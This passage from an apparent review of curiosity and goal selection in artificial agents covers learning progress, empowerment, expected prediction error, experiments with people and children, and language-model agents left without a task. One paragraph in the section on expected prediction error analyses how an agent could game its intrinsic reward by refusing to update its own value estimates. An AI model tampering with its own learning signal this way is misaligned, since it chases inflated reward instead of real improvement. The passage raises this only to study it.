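| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.88* |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* | 1.04* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* | 0.76* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

These numbers come from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between individual games, so they are not points on the five-point scale. There were no significant differences in how difficult the games seemed or how helpful they would be for learning about the room.

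The matched games were not just copies. In one, players had to throw balls onto the top shelf within 30 seconds, which was not in any human game. The researchers also found substantial differences between the recordings that satisfied parts of each human game and those that satisfied its match.

But the ratings don't prove that people like the two kinds equally. The standard error for the first comparison of human-likeness is 0.27, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.7, about half the gap between human and unmatched games. The raters also didn't agree closely with each other.

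The unmatched games are more relevant to goal discovery because they are furthest from anything a person had proposed. Their parts often made sense separately but not together. In one, the player throws golf balls at a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin. The comparison also somewhat favored these games, because the researchers excluded the ten with the lowest fitness after seeing how far they fell below the rest.

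Higher fitness predicted that people would find a game more human-like, easier to understand and more fun to play, but less creative. The researchers think the fitness function gives its highest scores to typical games, which is understandable because it learned from 98 examples. This makes it less useful for an agent meant to find goals nobody has thought of.

### Nearly 400 goals in a simpler world

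In a 2025 follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 goals in a game like Angry Birds. The player chooses the power and angle of a single shot, then watches the ball hit boxes, conveyor belts and portals. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each broken box. Another gave 10 points for landing in a bin and 5 for passing over the conveyors without touching a portal, and subtracted 5 for touching one.

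If power and angle are whole numbers, only 36,000 shots are possible, so a computer can run a goal's program on every one and fully measure how hard the goal is. In the bedroom, the researchers could only check whether somebody had already done something similar.

After trying their own goals, people tended to rate them as harder if a small error in the shot lost them a lot of points. The correlation was weak, at 0.22, but there was no such correlation in the ratings they gave before playing. They may not have realized how much precision their goals required until they tried them. An agent could easily make the same mistake about a goal it invents.

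The researchers also used the programs to infer people's goals. Their method took at least six shots by one participant and a list of two to eight goals for the same level, calculated how likely the shots would be for somebody pursuing each goal, and chose the most likely goal. It did much better than chance. With a method like this, the robot could watch a resident throw socks into a basket and work out what counts as a good throw.

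### What a goal generator still lacks

The bedroom model can produce the game of throwing balls onto the top shelf, complete with a working test, but it never throws a ball and is unaffected if somebody else does. It has no policy that takes the program as an input, and it ranks games only by how much they look like something a person would write. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving such goals to artificial agents and adding terms for novelty or learning progress to the fitness function. The agents with proto-goals and sentences do pursue the goals they compose, but those goals are much simpler.

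All three methods also start with parts that somebody else chose. The designer writes the proto-goals, the caregiver supplies the words, and the researchers define conditions such as "in motion". If none of the parts has anything to do with light, no combination of them will mean "lamp lit". Bagaria and colleagues mention learning the proto-goals as future work. The robot might get some proto-goals from its own experience. A test built from the features that made an event novel is also a yes-or-no test, so the robot could combine it with others.

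The robot could easily compose the goal for the ramp, "study door lying on stairs", but even with better parts to compose from, the usual ways of filtering out nonsense would count against that goal. An agent that drops every proto-goal it has never observed would drop this one, and a fitness function that checks whether anyone has done something before would give it a lower score. Both checks would also count against "stairs lying on study door", so the robot can't use them to tell which of the two is worth trying.

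## Choosing which goals are worth pursuing

"Study door lying on stairs" is one of thousands of goals that the robot could now state and test. On an evening without parcels, it could light the lamp, raise the dumbwaiter, crank open the skylight or try to get into the room behind the painted door. Molinaro and Collins would treat this as an ordinary choice between options of different value, but the robot first needs a way to assign those values.

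Gershman proposes five criteria for a rule that assigns them:

1. The agent should end up pursuing a broad range of goals, without cycling through a few favourites.
2. It should expand that range efficiently, by preferring goals it can achieve in its present condition and moving on quickly afterwards.
3. The rule should reuse calculations that the agent already makes when it pursues a goal.
4. The agent shouldn't be able to satisfy the rule by deceiving itself, for example by treating every state as rewarding.
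5. The rule should not depend on awkward design decisions, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

None of these criteria measures whether a goal is useful to anybody. A robot that learned to turn every knob in the house to every possible angle would do well on the first two. Gershman grants that an agent specializing in a few goals might do perfectly well in its niche, but wants broad coverage because of its supposed link with general intelligence. The criteria therefore suit a robot with a fixed job less well than one preparing for unforeseeable demands.

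### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's success at a goal is improving. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, calculate it from the last 15 attempts:

progress = |success rate in the first 10 − success rate in the last 9|

Suppose the robot's attempts to raise the dumbwaiter, with 1 for a success, went 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1. It succeeded four times in the first ten attempts and seven times in the last nine, so its progress is |0.40 − 0.78| = 0.38. The two stretches share four attempts. Its progress is 0 for both the lamp, where all 15 attempts succeeded, and the painted door, where all 15 failed. The robot therefore chooses the dumbwaiter. It would choose the lamp if it preferred high success rates, or the painted door if it preferred low ones.

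The vertical bars make a fall in success count as much as a rise. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for this over a formula that becomes negative when an agent's errors increase. If the lever wears out and the robot's success falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the negative version steers the robot away from the lever when it most needs practice. People seem to respond to such changes by exploring. In one experiment that Chartouny and colleagues cite, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back to 5%.

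With absolute values, random ups and downs no longer cancel out, so they register as progress. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the true progress is 0, but the formula with 15 attempts gives about 0.14 on average. A longer window would reduce this error, but the robot would take longer to detect real changes.

The window also covers only past performance. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines progress as performance after some further training minus performance now, and the robot needs to know this future gain. Past progress is a good substitute only if improvement continues at a similar pace. A robot that has just mastered the dumbwaiter still has a high score for it, because the window includes its early failures. A goal that it has never tried has no score. *The Curious U* describes learning progress as an approximation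 that takes little computation but is optimal only under specific assumptions, and notes that the theory doesn't specify one standard way to compute it.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes a variant that would measure success only after the agent has had some time to adapt to the task, but leaves testing it to future work. The variant would suit a robot that always fails in its first few attempts to turn an unfamiliar crank.

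### Empowerment

Instead of measuring how the robot is improving, we could measure how much it is able to do. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the resulting state. The first term on the right, an entropy, is large when many different states could follow. The second is large when the agent can't predict the result even after choosing its actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available sequences. As *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) emphasizes, the actions are potential ones, so a robot can have high empowerment while standing still.

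If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the robot can reach in a given number of steps. If the robot can reach 16 states in five steps from the study door, its empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With the key it can also enter the study, so it can reach 24 states and its empowerment is about 4.6 bits. This difference gives the robot a reason to fetch the key even if no parcel ever arrives. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the difference "empowerment gain" and illustrates it with grid worlds in which the agent does or doesn't have a key.

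Empowerment handles noise well. The television shows a huge number of pictures, but none of the robot's actions affects which one comes next, so the two entropies are equal and their difference is 0. The same is true of the cat. But an intact vase adds to the robot's empowerment, because the robot can leave it intact or break it. Once the vase is broken, only one of those outcomes is left.

However, nothing in the formula makes the robot lose interest, because the hall offers as many options on the thousandth day as on the first. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may stay in a fairly small area from which it can switch between many states. A robot might never leave a panel with ten light switches, because it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns there, worth 10 bits.

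The result also depends on which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a "sensor" that picks out the components the agent seeks to control. If the sensor leaves out lights, the panel has no value. This seems to violate Gershman's fifth criterion, since a designer's choice of sensor determines which goals look worthwhile. Empowerment can also take a lot of computation to calculate. Six actions over ten steps give more than 60 million possible sequences.

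To choose among goals, an agent can apply the same idea to skills. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe a system called Variational Intrinsic Control, which rewards an agent that starts in state s₀, pursues goal g and ends in state sₜ with

log q(g | s₀, sₜ) − log p(g | s₀)

Here p is the probability of choosing the goal, and q is the probability that a second network assigns to it after seeing only the initial and final states. Suppose a robot chooses among eight goals with equal probability. If the final state reveals which goal it was pursuing, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits. If two goals always lead to the same final state, the reward for either is 2 bits. If the final state reveals nothing about the goal, the reward is 0. The robot then becomes more likely to choose the goals that earned more from that initial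 state.

Lintunen and colleagues point out that measures of learning progress usually leave out the agent's current situation. A robot on the landing might therefore go all the way down to the dumbwaiter, even if it had an excellent chance to practise something upstairs.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman's own rule, which favours goals that still promise pleasant surprises, scores each goal by the expected discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors that the agent will encounter while pursuing it:

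U(s₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Writing V̂ for the agent's estimate of the value, the first terms are

δ₀ = r₁ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₂ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₃ + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

When we add these up, γV̂(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²V̂(s₂). Every estimate cancels except the first one and the last one, and the last shrinks to nothing as its discount grows. This leaves the discounted rewards minus V̂(s₀). The expected value of the discounted rewards is V(s₀), the true value under the robot's policy, so

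U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

For example, suppose the robot is three steps from raising the dumbwaiter, and its value estimates along the way are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors are 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07, then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, and finally 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their discounted sum is 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.61, which equals the true value, 0.81, minus the first estimate, 0.2.

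The terms cancel only if the estimates stay fixed during the calculation. If the robot corrected V̂(s₁) between the first step and the second, the two terms containing it would no longer be equal. Gershman therefore assumes that the estimates don't change, or change slowly.

The rule treats four kinds of goal as follows:

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: lamp lit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
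| Learnable: dumbwaiter raised | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Impossible: robot behind the painted door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated: skylight open | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The robot chooses the dumbwaiter. As the robot learns to raise it, V̂ approaches V, the score falls to 0, and the robot moves on to another goal. The lamp has the highest value, but the robot no longer chooses it and so doesn't stand at the lever all day.

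Gershman also considers a mixed rule, because an agent might still prefer higher values after it has learned everything:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The weight α runs from 0, which gives the original rule, to 1, which counts only value. The lamp then scores 0.9α and the dumbwaiter 0.5 + 0.1α. These are equal when 0.8α = 0.5, so the lamp overtakes the dumbwaiter once α exceeds 0.625:

| Goal | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
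|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Dumbwaiter raised | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Robot behind the painted door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skylight open | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

With a small α, the robot would still start with the dumbwaiter. But after it had mastered the dumbwaiter, the scores would be 0.9α for the lamp and 0.6α for the dumbwaiter, so however small α was, the robot would go back to the lamp and stay there until it found something new to learn.

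### What the agent would have to know

As with the attic, the agent can't compute U = V − V̂ because it doesn't know V. Its best guess at V is V̂, so its best guess at U is 0 for every goal. If it knew that its estimate for the dumbwaiter was 0.5 too low, it would correct the estimate.

It is also unclear which policy V refers to. Suppose the robot can't yet raise the dumbwaiter at all and knows it. Under its present policy, V and V̂ are both 0, so the score is 0 even though the skill would be easy to learn. To get 0.5, the robot would have to use the value of the policy it would have after practising. It would then have to predict its own improvement, which is the same problem that learning progress has.

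The robot might get some of this information from elsewhere. If its estimates for cranks and levers have usually been too low, it could expect the next one to be too low as well. It could also watch the residents. Molinaro and Collins describe social cues as a proxy for how attainable, desirable and costly a goal is, and note that people often pick up goals by watching others pursue them. If a resident sends the dumbwaiter up every morning, that is good evidence that it works. But nobody has ever used the study door as a ramp, so the robot couldn't use other people's behavior or its own record to decide whether to prefer "study door lying on stairs" to "stairs lying on study door".

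Mastered goals, such as the lamp, and impossible goals, such as the painted door, both score 0, so a robot that has run out of learnable goals has no reason to choose the lamp over the door. Any α above 0 breaks this tie in favour of the lamp, but it also makes the robot return to its favourite goals.

Gershman argues that an agent can't cheat the fourth criterion by treating everything as rewarding, because this would raise its estimates along with the values and bring the score to 0. But an agent could still cheat by refusing to raise its estimates. If the robot kept its estimate for the lamp at 0, lighting it would be worth 0.9 every time. Gershman replies that inflating errors by learning slowly would reduce value, which is true if the robot needs accurate estimates to act well. A robot that had already mastered the lever would lose nothing by keeping its estimate at 0, so it must be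 unable to tamper with its own learning.

Gershman does not argue separately that the rule meets the fifth criterion, and reports no simulations. The paper describes the framework as "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm", and leaves open which settings work well and whether the approach can handle a vast number of goals.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025). Its agent favours actions that it expects to produce positive temporal-difference errors. The agent learned significantly faster on a variety of tasks, including grid worlds and classic control problems, and the bias helped most where ordinary exploration had trouble finding a good policy. This suggests that an agent can learn to predict its own errors well enough to benefit. But the agent chose actions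 within a given task, so the experiments don't show whether the same signal would be useful for choosing goals.

Gershman also describes an older system, from 2007, that comes closer to choosing goals. It had several "experts", each learning its own way of acting, and a selector that decided which one was in control. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the temporal-difference error of the expert it chose, so it favoured experts that were likely to improve.

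### Good surprises and bad ones

Many agents seek errors of either sign. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, train one policy to maximize the external reward and another to maximize the absolute temporal-difference error of the first. They found three reasons why this tends to be unstable, and a remedy for each:

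- The exploring policy may gather experience too unlike what the main policy needs. The agent therefore gets a suggestion from each policy at every step and chooses between them at random, favouring whichever has the greater expected advantage.
- The exploring policy has a reason to avoid finishing. Suppose a delivery would end the episode with an error of 1, while wandering produces an error of 0.12 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless wandering is worth 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2, so the robot puts off the delivery. Griesbach and D'Eramo replace the sum with the largest single discounted error, which makes the delivery worth 1 and the wandering 0.12.
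- The errors change as the main policy learns. The exploring policy therefore receives a summary of the main value network, consisting of its outputs for 16 test inputs.

They added this method to two standard algorithms and ran each version of each environment with 20 random seeds. The better combination performed well without retuning, whether rewards were frequent, rare or offset by a cost for every action. They compared it only with the two standard algorithms, so it may not do better than other exploration methods.

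Signed errors avoid the second problem without an extra fix. Because the estimates cancel, the robot gains nothing by collecting small errors along the way, and delay only reduces V.

The three signals also respond differently to noise and failure. The table compares them for a lever that either works or doesn't on a single pull, with a reward of 1 when it works:

| Situation | Signed error | Unsigned error | Learning progress |
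|---|---|---|---|
| Always works, as the robot expects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never works, as the robot expects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works at random half the time, as the robot expects | 0 | 0.5 | 0, but about 0.14 as measured over 15 attempts |
| Used to work 90% of the time, now works 30% | −0.6 | 0.66 | 0.6 |

An agent that seeks signed errors is best at ignoring the random lever, because the good and bad surprises cancel out. An agent that seeks unsigned errors would keep pulling the lever forever, but it would ignore the television's static once it learned that the static doesn't affect its rewards. This is an advantage over signals based on predicting the whole image, which can leave an agent caught in the noise trap.

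In the last row, the signed error makes the robot avoid the lever. This protects it from bad surprises, which Gershman considers an advantage because an agent that likes all surprises may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. But the robot may stop practising a skill it could recover. Learning progress with absolute values sends it back to the lever, which is sensible if the robot has forgotten the movement but wastes time if the lever is broken.

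Boredom works similarly in all three, since each signal falls to 0 once the robot has fully mastered a reliable goal. None of them distinguishes a mastered goal from a hopeless one.

The negative score for overrated goals could also make mistakes persist. If the robot predicted that the skylight would turn out to be worth less than it had estimated, it would stay away and never correct its estimate. Gershman sees the same pattern in people. Those at risk of Huntington disease, for example, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

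Other findings seem to show the opposite. In an experiment from 1974, pigeons gave up a guaranteed reward for a 50% chance of one, as long as a coloured light signalled early whether it was coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons' estimates were too low. The theory can thus explain why animals seek information, if their estimates are too low, and why they avoid it, if their estimates are too high. Unless researchers measure the estimates separately, it will be hard to find a result that contradicts the theory.

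### How people divide their practice

Experiments on learning progress are more advanced. Ten and colleagues had 382 adults play four guessing games online. In each game, players saw a monster from one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, players divided 250 more rounds among the games as they liked.

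The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. These players spent 37% of their free rounds on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players had no objective and spent the most rounds, 33%, on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of them mastered all three learnable games by getting 13 out of 15 right in each. Having an objective made people choose harder games, but it also led some to keep working at a game they could never master.

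To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each game a score,

score = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × learning progress

and found the weights that best predicted each player's choices. The formula with both terms was the best fit for 71% of the players with an objective and 74% of those without. Among players guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games. Among those guided mainly by a preference for low success rates, 35% did. The second group increasingly chose the random game over the hardest learnable one.

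This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but not that people generally seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was about 0.08 for players without an objective and 0.06 for players with one, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many players must have had negative weights, and so avoided games in which their success was changing. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to follow progress, so the players who did may have learned more for other reasons.

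In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar influence when people explored environments containing noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they moved on, they favoured environments where they expected to make progress and ones that looked new.

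### Progress without any success

Someone trying every code on a combination lock fails each time until the last, so the success rate doesn't change, but each failure rules out a code. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2024, call this latent learning progress. They measure what remains to be done:

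remaining = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

The measure drops to 0 as soon as the person finds the solution. If the dumbwaiter has 24 possible lever sequences and the robot has tried 18 without success, a quarter remain. Ordinary learning progress would still be 0.

They tested the idea with 175 university students, who played alchemists learning to brew six potions. On each of 144 trials, a student chose a potion, added ingredients in some order, and found out whether the flask filled. Four of the potions required two ingredients, with 12 possible sequences, and the other two required four ingredients, with 24 possible sequences. One of the longer recipes combined two of the shorter ones, so a student who realized this could skip much of the search.

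Students chose each longer recipe on 19% of trials and each shorter one on 15%, even though they succeeded 33% of the time with the longer recipes and 51% with the shorter ones. The best explanation of their choices combined success rate with latent progress and accounted for about 63% of the students. An explanation that combined success rate with ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%. On average, students preferred potions that they hadn't mastered but were close to solving. Many stuck with one potion, tried its sequences in order and moved on only after finding the right sequence.

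Eight students were exceptions and kept making a few potions they already knew. They succeeded on 67% of their trials when they could choose, but on only 46% when the test required every potion.

The task made latent progress unusually easy to track because each potion had one correct sequence, the feedback was always reliable, and students could count the possibilities. Ordinary learning progress is a weak baseline in this task, since it stays at 0 until the first success. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to this task and that people usually invent goals instead of picking them from a list.

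Latent progress could also mislead a robot that was wrong about what was possible. If the painted door had a handle with 24 positions, the robot would seem to be one step from success after trying 23 of them.

### Children who take the long way round

The students and the participants who guessed about monsters could all have been trying to learn. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) studied goals that are harder to explain as attempts to learn. In one task, the pencil experiment that Gershman describes, children could take a pencil from a cup on a desk or reach for one on the wall. In the other, they had to fetch a box of stickers from the middle of a spiral marked on the floor. Each of the 38 four- and five-year-olds did one task after a request for help and the other after an invitation to play.

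When an adult asked for help, 31 of the 38 children took the easy way, but 25 took a harder one when the adult suggested a game. The difference was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children who were helping walked straight to the box, while 12 of the 19 who were playing took a detour or moved awkwardly. With the pencils, 13 of 19 chose the wall when playing and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance.

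The children were not acting at random. Of the 12 who didn't run straight to the stickers, 11 stayed on the spiral throughout. One child walked around it five times, and at one point picked up the stickers and put them back to do another lap.

Chu and Schulz found the same preference when children had to search for something. The children chose whether to look for a ball in a single drawer or a set of 12, or for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. In the first version, 9 of 40 four- and five-year-olds started with the larger set when they needed the object, compared with 24 of 40 in play. In a second version, the numbers were 10 and 30 of 40. Most of the children could say which search would be easier. The three-year-olds preferred the larger set in both situations, so they may not have understood the difference in effort, or they may have been playing all along.

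Gershman interprets the jumping and the spiral as choices with less predictable results, from which children can learn about their own abilities. That could explain the first lap of the spiral, but it explains the fifth less convincingly. If the child's expectations matched their abilities by then, the expected prediction error would be close to 0, and so would learning progress. Chu and Schulz doubt that rewards for learning, as researchers usually define them, can explain this kind of play. They suggest that children enjoy changing the costs and rewards of a task, and that inventing problems may help them come up with new ideas later.

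The wording of the instructions allows a simpler explanation. The adults mentioned a "game", and children know that games have unnecessary rules. The play trial also came second in all the search experiments. Still, nobody had told the children to follow the spiral, so they chose that part of the goal themselves.

### An agent without favourites

A designer could also train the agent to reach all goals instead of ranking them by worth. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) tried this in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, using software that turns an ordinary reinforcement-learning environment into one with many goals. The agent ignores the external reward, and any observation can be a goal. It learns by hindsight, treating whatever it reaches as if that had been the goal. After training, a user can give it a particular observation to reach.

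The agent still needs some way to decide what to practise next. Åström and colleagues compared three: choosing uniformly at random, favouring places it had rarely visited, and favouring goals whose success rate p was close to a target p*. The third method gives each region of the environment a weight of

w = 1/(|p − p*| + 0.01)ⁿ

where n controls how strongly the agent prefers the target rate. They compared these agents with a standard one that learned from the external reward:

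| Environment | Result on the standard task | Success across many goals |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, a grid with predictable moves | Found the best route slightly sooner than the standard agent | Reached all 38 cells that it could reach, out of 48 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery ice | Two to three times slower to a similar reward with two of the methods, and worse with the third | Average fairly stable, individual goals unstable |
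| Pathological Mountain Car, a car between an easy hill and a hard one | Reached the hard hill now and then; the standard agent reached it in two of eight runs | Average rose slowly, individual goals unstable |

The agent did well in Cliff Walking even though it never saw the reward, but the grid is small enough for it to practise every goal. In the house, ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations that an observation could take. Many of these could never occur, so if the robot chose goals uniformly, it would waste much of its time on them.

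Choosing goals with a middling success rate worked less well on the ice, where practice can't raise the success rate of some goals beyond a limit. Suppose the target success rate is 0.5, n is 1, and the floor is so slippery that the robot can reach a certain spot only half the time. That spot has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, compared with about 2.4 for a goal that the robot reaches 90% of the time. The robot therefore keeps practising the spot even though it can't do any better. Choosing goals by learning progress would mostly avoid this, since the success rate there has stopped changing.

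The instability is more worrying for someone who wants to use the agent. On Frozen Lake, random slipping on the ice might explain it, but Mountain Car's physics isn't random, and success at individual goals still rose and fell during training. Åström and colleagues suspect forgetting or some other problem with training. A robot like this could improve steadily on average and still be unable to open the study door when it has a parcel to deliver there. Absolute learning progress might help by sending the robot back to skills that had declined, but their experiments didn't include it.

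## Language-model agents without a stated goal

Before touching the door, a robot could probably use a language model to tell that "study door lying on stairs" is worth trying and "stairs lying on study door" is not. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people have written a lot about ramps and very little about laying staircases on doors.

People mostly write about what they find useful, surprising or funny, so a language model trained on their text picks up a rough sense of what interests them. This gives an agent a kind of judgement that the earlier methods lack. Learning progress, empowerment and expected prediction error all start from the agent's own experience, and none of them takes account of whether a goal is useful.

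### Filtering goals for interest

Suppose the house has 10 knobs, and the robot can turn each to 10 angles. It could make steady learning progress on all 100 settings, and nearly all of them would be dull. OMNI, a system that researchers introduced in 2023, deals with this by adding a language model's judgement to learning progress:

1. It measures the agent's learning progress on each task in a large set.
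2. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the others would be interesting to learn.
3. It sharply reduces the weight of the tasks that the model calls boring, and then picks tasks to practise according to both progress and weight.

A robot that chooses tasks in proportion to its progress would practise raising the dumbwaiter less than 1% of the time if its progress were 0.2 on that task and 0.3 on each of 100 knob settings. If the model labels the knob settings boring and the system cuts their weight to a thousandth, their combined weight falls to 0.03, and the robot practises raising the dumbwaiter 87% of the time. In simulated worlds, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that picked tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

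OMNI chooses from tasks that somebody has listed. In its successor, OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes new tasks, including the code for a simulated world and for the test of success. This is much closer to goal discovery, but *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems still filter or optimize their tasks with an explicit standard, such as a notion of interestingness.

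A filter like this favours what people have already found interesting enough to write about. It would probably accept the ramp, which is new to the robot but not to people. It might reject a goal that nobody has thought of, for much the same reason that the fitness function for bedroom games gave its highest scores to typical games.

### Predicting progress on untried goals

An agent that states its goals in words may have tens of thousands of them, too many to try each one the 15 times that the usual measure of learning progress requires.

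MAGELLAN, a system from 2025, gets around this by predicting success from the wording of the goal. The agent is itself a language model, which learns by reinforcement, and it already represents similar sentences in similar ways. MAGELLAN trains a predictor on top of those representations, using the outcomes of the agent's attempts, and keeps an older copy of the predictor for comparison. The estimated progress on a goal is the difference between the two predictions:

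| Goal | Attempts so far | Older prediction | Current prediction | Estimated progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dumbwaiter | 40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Crank open the skylight | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Get the cat onto the stairs | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the robot example, which uses made-up numbers, the method adds a score for the skylight before the first attempt, because practising with one crank has raised the prediction for another.

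MAGELLAN was the only method tested that let the agent master every achievable goal in a text-based world with a large and changing set of goals, many of them impossible. Methods that tracked each goal separately needed too many attempts, and methods that pooled similar goals needed an expert to group them.

Similar wording can also mislead the robot. After it has learned to open the study door, its prediction for "open the living-room door" may rise too, even if that door is only painted on the wall. The robot would have to fail a few times before correcting the prediction. MAGELLAN makes it practical to choose among far more goals than an agent could ever try, but it doesn't come up with the goals.

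### Ten cycles with no task

OMNI and MAGELLAN both use a language model inside a training procedure. A simpler experiment is to give a language-model agent no task and see what it does.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents without a stated goal, three times each. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent could only store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

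Every agent found something to do. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some developed a philosophical account of what they were.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
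| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent recalled how ants find routes by following scent trails, then thought of a "negative" scent that would repel ants from bad routes. It turned this idea into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a program to test it. The agent couldn't run code, so it traced the program by hand and found four bugs.

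A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first looked at its notes about itself. It recorded the prediction as false and switched to predicting only the type of action. Predicting its own actions counts as a real goal because the agent had set itself a test it could fail.

The consistency within models is striking, but the settings may explain some of it. All six models ran at a temperature of 0.2 or below, so there was very little randomness in their choice of words, which makes three similar runs less surprising. Grok 4, however, ran at 0 and still showed all three patterns. The prompt also encouraged activity by describing the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", so an agent that did nothing would have been ignoring it.

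The operator also had some influence. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that it was to see what would emerge from free exploration. When an Opus agent connected its own identity to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the operator challenged the link, and the agent moved on to scientific theories of consciousness.

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text, and most of them probably do. The agents could observe only their own notes and the operator's replies, so nothing like a lever and a lamp could surprise them.

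### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave their agent, Eko, a small simulated island to observe. Eko is an ordinary coding assistant that controls a body on the island, which has platforms of various heights, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads the positions, shapes, colours and names of objects as text. It can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It isn't told that new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

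Each session starts with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stops, an automatic message asks it to continue. Every hour the island returns to its starting state and the agent starts a new session, keeping only the files that it has written. The researchers ran 54 agents in all:

| Model | Agents | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a shorter prompt and no description of its character | 5 | 30 |
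| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |

The instructions for the main group of 13 didn't mention building, climbing or games, but they described the agent as one that was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring and learning new things. So although the agent had no task, doing nothing for thirty hours would not have fitted this description.

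The 13 agents started from the same state but did different things, including climbing, stacking cubes, laying out patterns on the ground and running experiments. One put the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop, and later set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. After throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of stones in memory of the ring. Another made a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of past figures and choosing something new, such as an anchor or a butterfly. Some agents rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

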